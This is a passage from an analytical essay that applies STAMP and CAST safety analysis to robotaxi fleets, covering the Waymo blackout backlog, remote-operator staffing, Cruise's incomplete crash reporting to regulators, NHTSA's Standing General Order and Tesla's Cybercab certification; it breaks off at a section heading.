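In the Cruise crash, the car moved off before the remote staff could look at the scene. A fleet adds another difficulty because many cars share the same staff. In STAMP terms, a fleet has a supervisory chain. The fleet operator decides how many cars are in service and how many remote operators are on duty. The remote operators send guidance to the cars over a wireless link, and the cars use it to send back images, status reports and requests for help.

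Cars in a robotaxi fleet generally run the same software, so an event that makes one car request help, such as a dead traffic light, will probably make nearby cars request it too. Human taxi drivers differ more, and a light that baffles one may not baffle the next. If the network fails, the cars all lose the remote operators' advice at once, and if the operators cannot keep up with requests, many cars are left waiting at the same time.

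### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. As many as 130,000 customers lost power, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), which describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Power returned to some areas that night and to others only after three days (SFist, *Waymo cars were looking for human remote confirmations at intersections during blackout*, 2025).

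Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

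The figure of 7,000 is hard to interpret because Waymo did not say how many cars stalled or for how long. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed safely could still count as a success.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, published after a shooting in March 2026. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 operators serve 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer at most 140 a minute. If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, about 24 cars are stopped at any moment. If a blackout shortens that interval to five minutes, a queue forms and about 300 cars are stopped, roughly twelve times as many, each for just over two minutes on average.

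Before Waymo published its account, Smith offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society: the wireless networks failed, the cars rejected the advice they received, or the company mishandled an overload of requests. Waymo's account confirms the overload but does not show whether better management would have shortened the queue.

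Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* says that the outage knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo does not mention this and could still tell its cars to park. Both accounts may be right if coverage failed only in places. Extra operators would shorten a queue but could not reach a car without a signal, so the remedy depends on whether cars lost coverage.

Waymo chose a remedy that could help in either case. One of its attorneys, Allison Drutchas, told an NHTSA forum that the usual safety redundancy had been counterproductive, and that the company had learned that a car should sometimes proceed on its own assessment even without an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages. The fleet grew while a rule designed for a small fleet stayed in place, which is the kind of change over time that an analyst looks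 for in the fourth step of CAST.

Relaxing the check also carries a risk, because its purpose was to catch mistakes and junctions are especially confusing in a blackout. Police officers were directing traffic at some of them, and police hand signals were one of the reasons for Waymo's recall of November 2026. Nothing published links that fault to the outage update, but an analyst should ask whether Waymo tested the update at junctions controlled by police.

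### A STAMP study of the blackout

In *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), Pimentel and Guska of the consultancy Omnex used the blackout as the starting point for an STPA. They presented the analysis at MIT's STAMP workshop in March 2026. They date the blackout to 22 December, when some areas may still have been without power, but Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) and Waymo's own account both place it on Saturday, 20 December.

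They want to prevent four losses: congestion at a junction, blocking emergency responders, crashes, and hitting pedestrians. They draw two control structures.

- In the first, the fleet operator directs one remote operator, who advises one car.
- In the second, M remote operators serve N cars over a wireless network. The cars can also communicate with one another, so the fleet could act in concert.

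In both control structures, the fleet can monitor the traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles at the junction but cannot control them. The second structure is needed to explain the blackout, because a diagram that gives every car its own operator cannot show a queue for operators.

Pimentel and Guska list two unsafe control actions: the car's software drives too timidly, or a remote operator gives wrong advice, such as reporting that a red light is green. They add a category of "inadequate" control actions, which harm traffic flow or the availability of the service. Their three examples are wrong advice from an operator about the status, nature or location of vehicles at the junction.

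The most obvious omission is an answer that comes late or never, which is what Waymo described. Operator overload appears in the study's loss scenarios, but as a cause with no matching control action. "Timid driving" is also too vague to count as an unsafe control action under Leveson and Thomas's rules. A more precise version, reconstructed here, is "the car does not proceed through a dark junction when the way is clear and traffic is waiting behind it". The distinction between unsafe and inadequate is also doubtful, because wrong advice about another vehicle's position could easily cause a crash.

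The table compares six of the study's loss scenarios with the evidence from 20 December. The comparison is a reconstruction, because Pimentel and Guska do not trace that day's events.

| Loss scenario | Evidence from the blackout |
|---|---|
| Power grid outage | Confirmed; nearly a third of the city lost power |
| Wireless outage | Reported by Axios, not mentioned by Waymo |
| Slow communication | Answers were late, but Waymo attributes this to the backlog |
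| Remote operator overload | Confirmed by Waymo |
| Reckless drivers outside the fleet | None mentioned in Waymo's account |
| Immobilised vehicles | Visible in videos; Smith saw images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis |

The study makes two additions to STAMP. One extends the analysis from safety to performance and availability, which is useful for a taxi fleet because a safe but stationary car can still do harm. An ordinary STPA could already include congestion, though, because Leveson and Thomas count the loss of anything a stakeholder values.

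The other addition treats visual monitoring as a separate feedback channel, whether the car monitors the junction through its cameras or an operator watches the camera feed. Drawing this channel separately reveals a weakness in the fleet's design, because the operator's view and advice travel over the same wireless link and losing it removes both. An earlier STPA study of remote driving had already included the operator's view of the road.

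Pimentel and Guska are least specific about solutions. Their constraints require the power grid, the wireless network, the operators' monitoring and the car's perception all to be acceptably reliable and fast, but they set no thresholds. A robotaxi company cannot enforce a constraint on the power grid, but it could enforce one on its own cars, such as a limit on how long a car may stand in a junction waiting for an operator's answer.

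Pimentel and Guska also want control actions to be proactive, robust, resilient, cautious and distributed across the fleet. These aims can conflict, since a resilient car falls back on its own rule when it gets no answer, while a cautious one may wait. They envision protocols for cars to negotiate who goes first, but specify none and report no simulation or trial. The study is therefore good evidence that STAMP can represent a fleet failure, but much weaker evidence about how to prevent one.

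### Earlier studies of fleet operators and remote driving

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had analysed fleet operation in more detail before the blackout. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) modelled an imaginary fleet of 100 to 300 driverless taxis. Its STPA contained 38 control actions and 35 kinds of feedback. The researchers combined STPA with event sequence diagrams (which follow a trip through its possible outcomes), fault trees (which break a failure down into its causes) and Concurrent Task Analysis. Using all four methods, they found 43 hazards and 912 ways in which they could arise. Twenty of the hazards concern remote operation, for example an operator failing to notice that a car needs help.

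In their model, the car responds first to any problem, and a remote operator is the backup. The two look fairly independent when the analyst follows one car, and the trip diagram allows only one disruptive event. But in a blackout, a single cause can confuse the car, cut its connection and overload the remote operator. The fault tree includes an outside connectivity failure, but this is the only basic event with no responsible party listed. The fleet operator cannot repair a phone network, but someone has to be responsible for what the cars do when it fails.

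The study's hypothetical operators also monitor their cars continuously, whereas Waymo's respond when a car requests help. Applying the study to Waymo without noting this difference would credit the company with continuous monitoring, which it does not claim to provide.

Ma and colleagues suggest a "Fleet Operational Design Domain", in which the fleet operator adds its own limits to the developer's, mainly to guarantee reliable communication. The idea could also cover staffing, though this is an inference from their proposal. A company would then take cars off the road, or send out fewer, once requests for help approached the number its operators could answer. Waymo paused its service during the blackout, but only after the delays had begun.

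A fixed limit on the number of cars per operator would be a poor rule. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025), which uses human reliability analysis rather than STPA, argues that the ratio should depend on how complex the tasks are and what performance the company needs. Waymo's figures imply one agent for about 43 cars, which may be plenty on an ordinary day but far too few in a blackout.

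Recovery crews can also become overloaded. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues noted in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (2022) that a team must physically retrieve a car stranded with a flat battery. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Software that recognises a power cut would not have stopped these cars from running out of power. The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

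Letting the remote operator drive introduces hazards of its own. Hoffmann and Diermeyer, in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (2021), applied STPA to remote driving over a cellular network. They found 17 unsafe control actions for the brake command alone. For one of these, failing to brake for an object ahead, they listed 27 possible causes, including a dirty camera lens, an image too compressed to show the object, poor training and a lost connection.

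Many of these causes apply to remote assistance too, because the assistant also sees the road through cameras and a network. The unsafe braking commands don't apply, since Waymo's agents cannot brake. Hoffmann and Diermeyer modelled one operator and one car, without the existing safety measures, so none of their 27 causes involves an operator being busy with another car. Remote driving would probably have worsened the disruption during the blackout, because it requires a continuous connection and more of an operator's time for each car.

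### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Early on a Sunday morning in March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The car was picking up a passenger near the scene and had stopped sideways across the road while trying to make a U-turn. According to Axios, a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later and took nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police reported no serious consequences.

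In a reconstruction, the unsafe control action is that the car did not clear the road while an ambulance waited behind it. Neither a blackout nor an overload explains this case. Axios does not report whether the car had asked for help before the officer made contact, so it is unclear whether the software, the remote staff or the procedure for taking over caused the delay. Adding staff would help only if the car had asked and nobody had answered.

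The officer also belongs in the control structure. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and one of them was the last safeguard in Austin. That safeguard worked, but it relies on people who are busiest in the emergencies when it is needed. Smith argues that first responders are in effect subsidising the industry. In July 2026 a federal lawmaker proposed standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

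Some robotaxis run by Amazon's Zoox also got stuck in an area of Las Vegas that police activity had blocked, and resolving the problem took about ten minutes even with remote assistants (Axios). Koopman argues that regulators who have seen a company mishandle a blackout should demand proof that it could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). This is reasonable, since an earthquake could cut power, damage networks and fill the streets with emergency vehicles all at once.

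### Stopping in a traffic lane

The definition of a minimal risk condition sets no criteria for an acceptable stop, so a company can argue that a car waiting in a traffic lane has met it. Smith has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard. He would class a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while waiting for remote assistance. If it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", he thinks it is arguably Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. He says he does not know which of these Waymo's cars do.

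Smith's argument is persuasive because a car that cannot leave the lane until somebody answers is relying on that person as its fallback. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) also notes that automated cars in general can often resume driving after a safety stop but sometimes need a remote human to get them moving again. On Smith's reading, whether the car is safe to deploy would depend partly on how many operators are on duty, and a backlog of requests would be a safety failure as well as a nuisance.

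A flat ban on stopping in a lane would go too far, because the Cruise car should have stayed in its lane after running over the pedestrian. Smith's comparison with a human driver allows for this, since a careful driver would have stayed there too. The comparison is harder to apply at a dark junction, where human drivers also hesitate, and an analyst would have to decide how long a pause is too long.

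The comparison also covers only one car at a time. A single car stopped in a lane may be a minor obstruction, but dozens can close a road to ambulances, even if each would pass the test alone. Smith points out that operators may have to free particular robotaxis before others can move, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent. In a STAMP reconstruction, the fleet therefore needs its own safety constraint, which only the fleet operator has the feedback to enforce. This constraint would limit how many cars may stand in traffic lanes in one area and for how long.

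## Tracing what regulators knew: crash reports, disclosure and investigations

Regulators have even less direct information about a robotaxi fleet than the company that runs it. NHTSA and California's DMV act on process models built largely from what others report. For each feedback channel, an analyst should establish what information it carries, how late that information arrives and who writes it. None of the documents below uses STAMP, so treating the agencies as controllers is a reconstruction.

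| NHTSA's channel | Who writes it | Delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order reports | The company | Five days, or until the following month | Near misses and mileage |
| Early warning reports | The manufacturer | Up to a quarter | Whether the car had automation |
| Complaints and petitions | Owners and the public | Until somebody decides to write | Data from inside the car |
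| Special crash investigations | NHTSA's investigators or contractors | Starts only once NHTSA knows of the crash | Most crashes, because each one needs an inspection |
| Data requests | The company, in answer to NHTSA | Weeks or months | Whatever NHTSA does not ask |

NHTSA's ability to choose crashes for special investigation depends on how quickly it receives reports. Its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that early warning reports arrive too late for the agency to identify crashes that need a prompt special investigation.

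The channels also detect different problems. When NHTSA investigated whether FSD breaks traffic laws, it cited 62 complaints, 4 media reports and only 14 reports under the Standing General Order. The order does not require a report when a car runs a red light without hitting anything. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition about Tesla robotaxis, supported by three links to videos. The agency opened a review 16 days after receiving the petition, although it had no crash on record.

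### What the Standing General Order requires

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names, currently 106, to report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Its rules are stricter for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) than for Level 2 systems.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
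|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |

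The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, and that notice can be an unverified allegation or a news story. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 revision took effect on 16 June. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the most serious crashes after learning of them. They no longer have to file an update within ten days and must update a report only when they receive materially new information. NHTSA also dropped most duplicate reports, empty monthly reports and some fields on the form, and added the $1,000 threshold.

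NHTSA gives practical reasons for the longer deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact NHTSA directly about notable crashes. This last reason is the weakest, because it relies on companies to volunteer information when they have the most to lose.

The agency estimates that the order will produce 9,574 reports and updates a year and that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on them, down from 31,319. It expects an analyst to need only 15 minutes each for three-quarters of them. Those reports would take about 1,800 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. An analyst reading quickly can pick out an alarming crash but is unlikely to notice that a company has left something out.

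Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. These fields are among the most useful to a CAST analyst because they show which software was in control, whether it was being used where its designers intended, and what happened in what order. NHTSA sees the unredacted report, but its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) states that the agency cannot share the confidential material with anyone else, including state governments. A state regulator may therefore know less than NHTSA about a car on the state's own roads.

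### Why the reports give no crash rates

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies need not report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose company A has 50 crashes in 10 million miles and company B has 20 in one million. B's crash rate is four times A's, but the reports alone would show only that A had more crashes.

The number of reported crashes also depends on whether a manufacturer's cars transmit data after a crash, so better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous. A manufacturer that receives this data may learn of an airbag deployment within minutes. Without it, the manufacturer may never hear of the crash, or may hear of it from an owner who does not mention the automation.

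When commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, the agency replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism and was not designed to compare companies. It can request mileage in a later investigation, as it did when it examined Tesla's Autopilot recall. Waiting is reasonable if the reports only need to flag possible problems, but it means the agency must choose what to investigate without knowing whether a rise in reports comes from worse software or more driving.

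Even good mileage figures may not show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Aleksandar Bauranov's 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo had logged 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026, which he calls somewhat better than human drivers. The American rate was 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. But with two deaths, a standard 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100 million miles, so the comparison is inconclusive.

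### The claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40%

NHTSA made its most prominent mistake with crash rates in the January 2017 report that closed the investigation it had opened after the Williston crash. The report stated that the crash rate of Tesla's cars fell by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles. NHTSA calculated these rates from mileage and crash data that Tesla supplied.

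The comparison was between miles driven before the software was installed and miles driven after, whether or not the driver had switched it on. Even with complete data, it could not have shown that Autosteer itself prevented crashes.

Quality Control Systems Corporation, a small statistical consultancy, sued for the underlying data and published its results in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. For most of the 43,781 cars, the records did not show the exact mileage when Autosteer was installed. Some cars had no mileage recorded before installation, and others had a gap between the last reading before it and the first one after. NHTSA left out the miles it could not assign to either period, and most of those miles belonged to cars with little or no recorded driving before Autosteer.

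Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles before an update and 10 million after it, with ten crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles in both periods, so the update had no effect. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the data but all ten crashes are counted, the earlier rate appears to be 1.67 per million miles, and the update appears to have cut the crash rate by 40%.

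Only 5,714 cars had apparently exact mileage for both periods, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the consultancy had discarded most of the cars. This objection is a good reason not to believe that Autosteer raised the crash rate by 59%, since the remaining cars may have been unusual and the consultancy itself doubted the data. But it does not support the 40% figure, which depended on the cars with missing mileage.

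NHTSA had already backed away from this finding in May 2018, when it said that its comparison was only cursory and that it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. Before then, a week after the Mountain View crash, Tesla had written that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%.

In a reconstruction, the faulty feedback formed a loop. The manufacturer supplied incomplete data, the regulator used them to calculate a reassuring figure, and the manufacturer presented that figure to the public as an independent finding. Confidentiality kept outsiders from checking the figure for two years. There is no evidence of how much it influenced NHTSA's decision to close the case, so an analyst should not treat it as the reason for the closure.

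### Who at Cruise knew about the dragging

After the Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, NHTSA needed one fact, that the car had moved again with a pedestrian underneath it. Many people at Cruise knew this before they met the regulators, and the failure that followed had nothing to do with mileage. The table follows the timeline in Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's report.

| Time | Inside Cruise | Information sent out |
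|---|---|---|
| 2 October, after 10:17 p.m. | A contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood | Police receive a 14-second video that stops before the dragging |
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | Employees involved later say they did not yet know | A press statement blames the Nissan |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer describes the dragging in a chat channel with 77 members | None |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses it | None |
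| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders decide not to change the press statement | None |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff have discussed the dragging while preparing | NHTSA is shown a video that freezes or goes black; nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | | The same happens with the DMV and the highway patrol |
| 1:40 p.m. | | NHTSA receives the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | | The one-day report to NHTSA omits the dragging |
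| 3:30 p.m. | | City transport, police and fire officials see the video clearly and ask about the dragging |
| 11 October | A paralegal checks for updates, but nobody mentions the dragging | The ten-day report omits it too |
| 13 October | | The DMV receives the full video |
| 19 October | | The CPUC receives the full video |
| 2 November | | The 30-day report describes the dragging |

The account of the video calls comes from Cruise's side. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash. In both versions, the DMV had no usable account from Cruise until ten days after the meeting.

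The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. That morning, Cruise published a blog post saying it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The post was misleading about timing, since the CPUC had received the video only five days earlier, after a formal request. Cruise employees said the CPUC had declined an earlier offer of the video.

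What NHTSA knew is harder to judge. It had the full video an hour before it received a written report that left out the most important event. But Quinn Emanuel did not interview regulators, so its report cannot show who at NHTSA watched the video that afternoon or what they understood. The agency told Cruise on 12 October that it intended to open an investigation, and Cruise argued the next day that one was unwarranted.

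### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The financial penalties came slowly. In June 2024, the CPUC approved a $112,500 penalty against Cruise. In September, NHTSA announced a consent order requiring Cruise to pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully and to report regularly on its fleet, including mileage. In November, the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company agreed to a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company meets their conditions.

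These penalties total just over $2.1 million. The DMV's suspension carried no fine but had a much larger effect, because it ended Cruise's driverless service in California three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars elsewhere, and chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned that November. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The crash and its aftermath, including the misleading report, probably contributed to that decision, but GM's stated reasons were commercial.

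### Testing Quinn Emanuel's explanation

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the public. It found that leaders had become fixated on correcting reports that the robotaxi had caused the crash. Cruise planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions.

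The messages support much of this. Before the full video was ready, the government-affairs team asked an engineer for a version that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and her landing in front of the car, and told him to "cut it there". Vogt had also made a four-second clip of only the impact. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone showed the clip at a regulatory meeting.

An explanation in terms of channels and incentives, reconstructed here, starts by comparing the meetings. Cruise's staff did not raise the dragging with NHTSA, the DMV or the city's agencies, and only the quality of the video varied. The city officials, who had a clear picture, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Cruise says the others did not because their connections were bad, but the connections could matter that much only because Cruise relied on the video alone to disclose the dragging, when one spoken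 sentence would have been enough.

The written reports had a different weakness. The first came almost 11 hours after the engineer's message. A paralegal handled the second, and in Quinn Emanuel's words "no one told" the paralegal that the facts needed adding. That omission could occur without any hostility towards regulators. Cruise had an incident playbook that assigned roles, but staff abandoned it as too laborious, so nobody was clearly responsible for comparing what the company knew with what it had told the authorities.

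Incentives help to explain why Cruise did not correct the omission despite many chances to do so. The same agencies could suspend its permits, so disclosure carried an immediate risk, while the consequences of silence were delayed and uncertain. But incentives alone do not explain the whole record, because a company determined to hide the dragging from NHTSA would hardly have uploaded the full video that afternoon.

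Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead now looks weaker, because ten months later Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. Companies settle for many reasons, and the admission does not show which individuals meant to mislead whom, but it is stronger evidence about the written report than the recollections of Cruise's own employees.

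The two explanations are compatible but lead to different remedies. Replacing bad leaders might be enough if they were the only problem, but if the channel was also at fault, a company with better leaders could repeat the mistake on a busy night. NHTSA could ask directly whether the car moved after the first impact. The order's list of fields that companies must update includes the car's movement before a crash but has no separate entry for movement afterwards, which is left to the narrative.

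The 2025 revision would not have prevented Cruise's omission. Cruise knew the facts before it filed its one-day report, so a five-day deadline would only have given it more time to file the same incomplete report. Dropping the ten-day update removes a chance to catch omissions, although that check failed at Cruise. Companies must now update their reports when they receive new information, but Cruise already had the information it left out.

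### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors. It had reported 14 crashes by the following February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The public could not read what had happened in these crashes because Tesla had redacted every narrative in full. It was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

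In May 2026, Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 crash narratives it had filed by then. Electrek concluded that the automation was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it found a few concerning. If that is right, the redactions had hidden evidence that largely favoured Tesla.

The narratives also showed that remote operators belong in the control structure. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in at least two crashes a remote operator was driving the car, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Without the narratives, an analyst would naturally have attributed these crashes to the driving software, when the unsafe control action may have come from the remote operator.

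Tesla seems to have continued its more open reporting. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable summary from September 2026, in which a robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. One report cannot show that Tesla leaves every narrative readable.

The change does not cover Tesla's Level 2 cars, which are far more numerous. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* says Tesla still redacts almost everything in the crash reports for these cars. Electrek's journalists are trying to match the redacted entries to fatal crashes that the press covered as ordinary accidents. A match can show that a known crash involved automation, but this method is more likely to identify deaths that local news covered.

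Employees may have information that no crash report contains. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent NHTSA a letter that criticised the statistics in Tesla's safety claims and included accounts from former workers who had labelled video from FSD cars. The workers described cars that nearly struck children. The order does not cover near misses of that kind. The accounts come from critics of the company and do not establish how often such near misses happen, but they show that workers could give NHTSA feedback missing from the crash reports.

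### How Tesla certified the Cybercab

The Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi, has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and told NHTSA that they met all applicable federal safety standards. The agency opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its decision that certain standards did not apply.

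American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. In control terms, the company judges first whether it has met the constraint. This works tolerably well when both sides agree on what a standard covers, but they may not agree about the Cybercab. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) points to a rule that a foot control must activate the service brakes, although the car has no pedal. Tesla holds that the rules on manual controls do not apply to the car, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026).

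Tesla's argument makes some sense, because a brake pedal has no obvious purpose in a car that nobody drives. NHTSA is rewriting several such standards, but it says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Amazon's Zoox instead petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). A petition gives NHTSA information before it decides, but NHTSA may not question a self-certified car until the car is already carrying passengers.

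On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. They covered the brakes, mirrors and turn signals, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Rivers reports that Tesla's public reply is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential.

NHTSA has the answers, but they are secret from everyone else, including competitors who want to know which standards they may treat as inapplicable. The public filing therefore does not show whether the answers are adequate. The investigation has not found that the Cybercab breaks a standard, and the document that opened it cites no crash.

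### Proposals for learning across companies

In October 2024, Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, and four co-authors used the Cruise case to argue for a different approach to regulation. The Taubman Center's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles* summarises their criticisms as too little priority for safety, poor transparency and minimal checking of what companies report. Fagan and his co-authors propose that companies expand in phases, write detailed incident response plans and accept stricter verification, with outside experts supplying skills that regulators lack.

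A response plan would not be enough on its own, because Cruise already had a playbook and abandoned it. A regulator would also have to see the company practise the plan. Verification addresses the Cruise failure more directly, because an outsider with access to the car's data could have compared the video with the report.

Bauranov contrasts robotaxis with aviation, where an accident at one airline can change practice at all of them. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, authorities required high-altitude stall training for airline pilots around the world, and Airbus replaced speed sensors across two models. In his robotaxi example, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise dragging, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it, and scraped five parked vehicles.

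He proposes four changes.

- NHTSA would develop a common classification of incidents, so that it could compare companies.
- Congress would let NHTSA order every operator to test for a hazard found at one of them, fix it and prove the fix by a deadline.
- The Standing General Order would cover near misses, sensor failures, emergency braking and remote takeovers.
- Independent investigators would publish analyses of the most significant incidents.

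The cross-company orders are the most promising of these because they would specify what a car must not do and leave each company to change its own software. Their effect would depend on their wording. An order issued after the Cruise crash that prohibited moving with a person underneath the car would not have covered Waymo's barrier case, but one that prohibited driving on until the car had identified and located whatever it hit might have.

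Bauranov also wants a voluntary, confidential system for reporting near misses, like the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976. More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging by the morning after the crash, and any of them could have used such a system. The information might not have reached the DMV quickly, however, because such systems protect the reporter and are better suited to finding patterns than to correcting one false report.

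His claim that the same accidents keep happening is plausible but hard to measure, because the database he cites contains no mileage.

NHTSA has declined most of these extensions for now, arguing that reports of near misses would add to the reporting burden and that verification before filing would delay urgent information. It says it checks company reports against police records, the press and complaints. The DMV's experience with Cruise supports cross-checking, since another agency supplied the missing fact, but it also shows that such a check can depend on chance conversations. NHTSA could avoid delaying reports by auditing a sample after they are filed.

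The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asks NHTSA to end Level 2 reports because the driver remains in control and because these systems were available in about half of new cars by the 2025 model year. It argues that NHTSA underestimates the work involved by counting only the reports filed, when companies must examine every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. Manufacturers submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early warning rules from 2018 to 2022, though many did not involve automation.

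The complaint about hidden work is fair. NHTSA's figures imply a labour cost of about $2.4 million a year, or $22,000 per company, and the true cost is probably higher. The case for ending Level 2 reports is much weaker. The association says that early warning reports and complaints would still provide good data, but those reports do not identify cars with Level 2 systems, and owners may not know or admit that the automation was on. Consumer Reports argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reports remain essential.

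The association would also cut the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with international rules. Judging by the timings in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, the shorter window could have excluded up to 12 of the 55 inadvertent Autosteer overrides that the agency examined in detail.

A crash report's narrative could reveal how a company's software makes decisions, and the order lets companies redact those words. Redacting whole narratives is harder to justify, because every other robotaxi operator reported without doing so and Tesla eventually reversed its own redactions.

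The association reasonably argues that a system covering most new cars should come from formal rulemaking. NHTSA plans to write the order into regulation. Until then, the reporting duty depends on the order itself, which runs for three years from April 2025.

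## Turning findings into recommendations and judging the analysis

CAST ends with an improvement programme. A recommendation belongs there only if somebody can carry it out and somebody can tell whether it worked. Each recommendation should name a controller with the power to make the change, the safety constraint the controller must enforce, and the feedback that will show whether the constraint holds.

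### Weak and strong recommendations from the same finding

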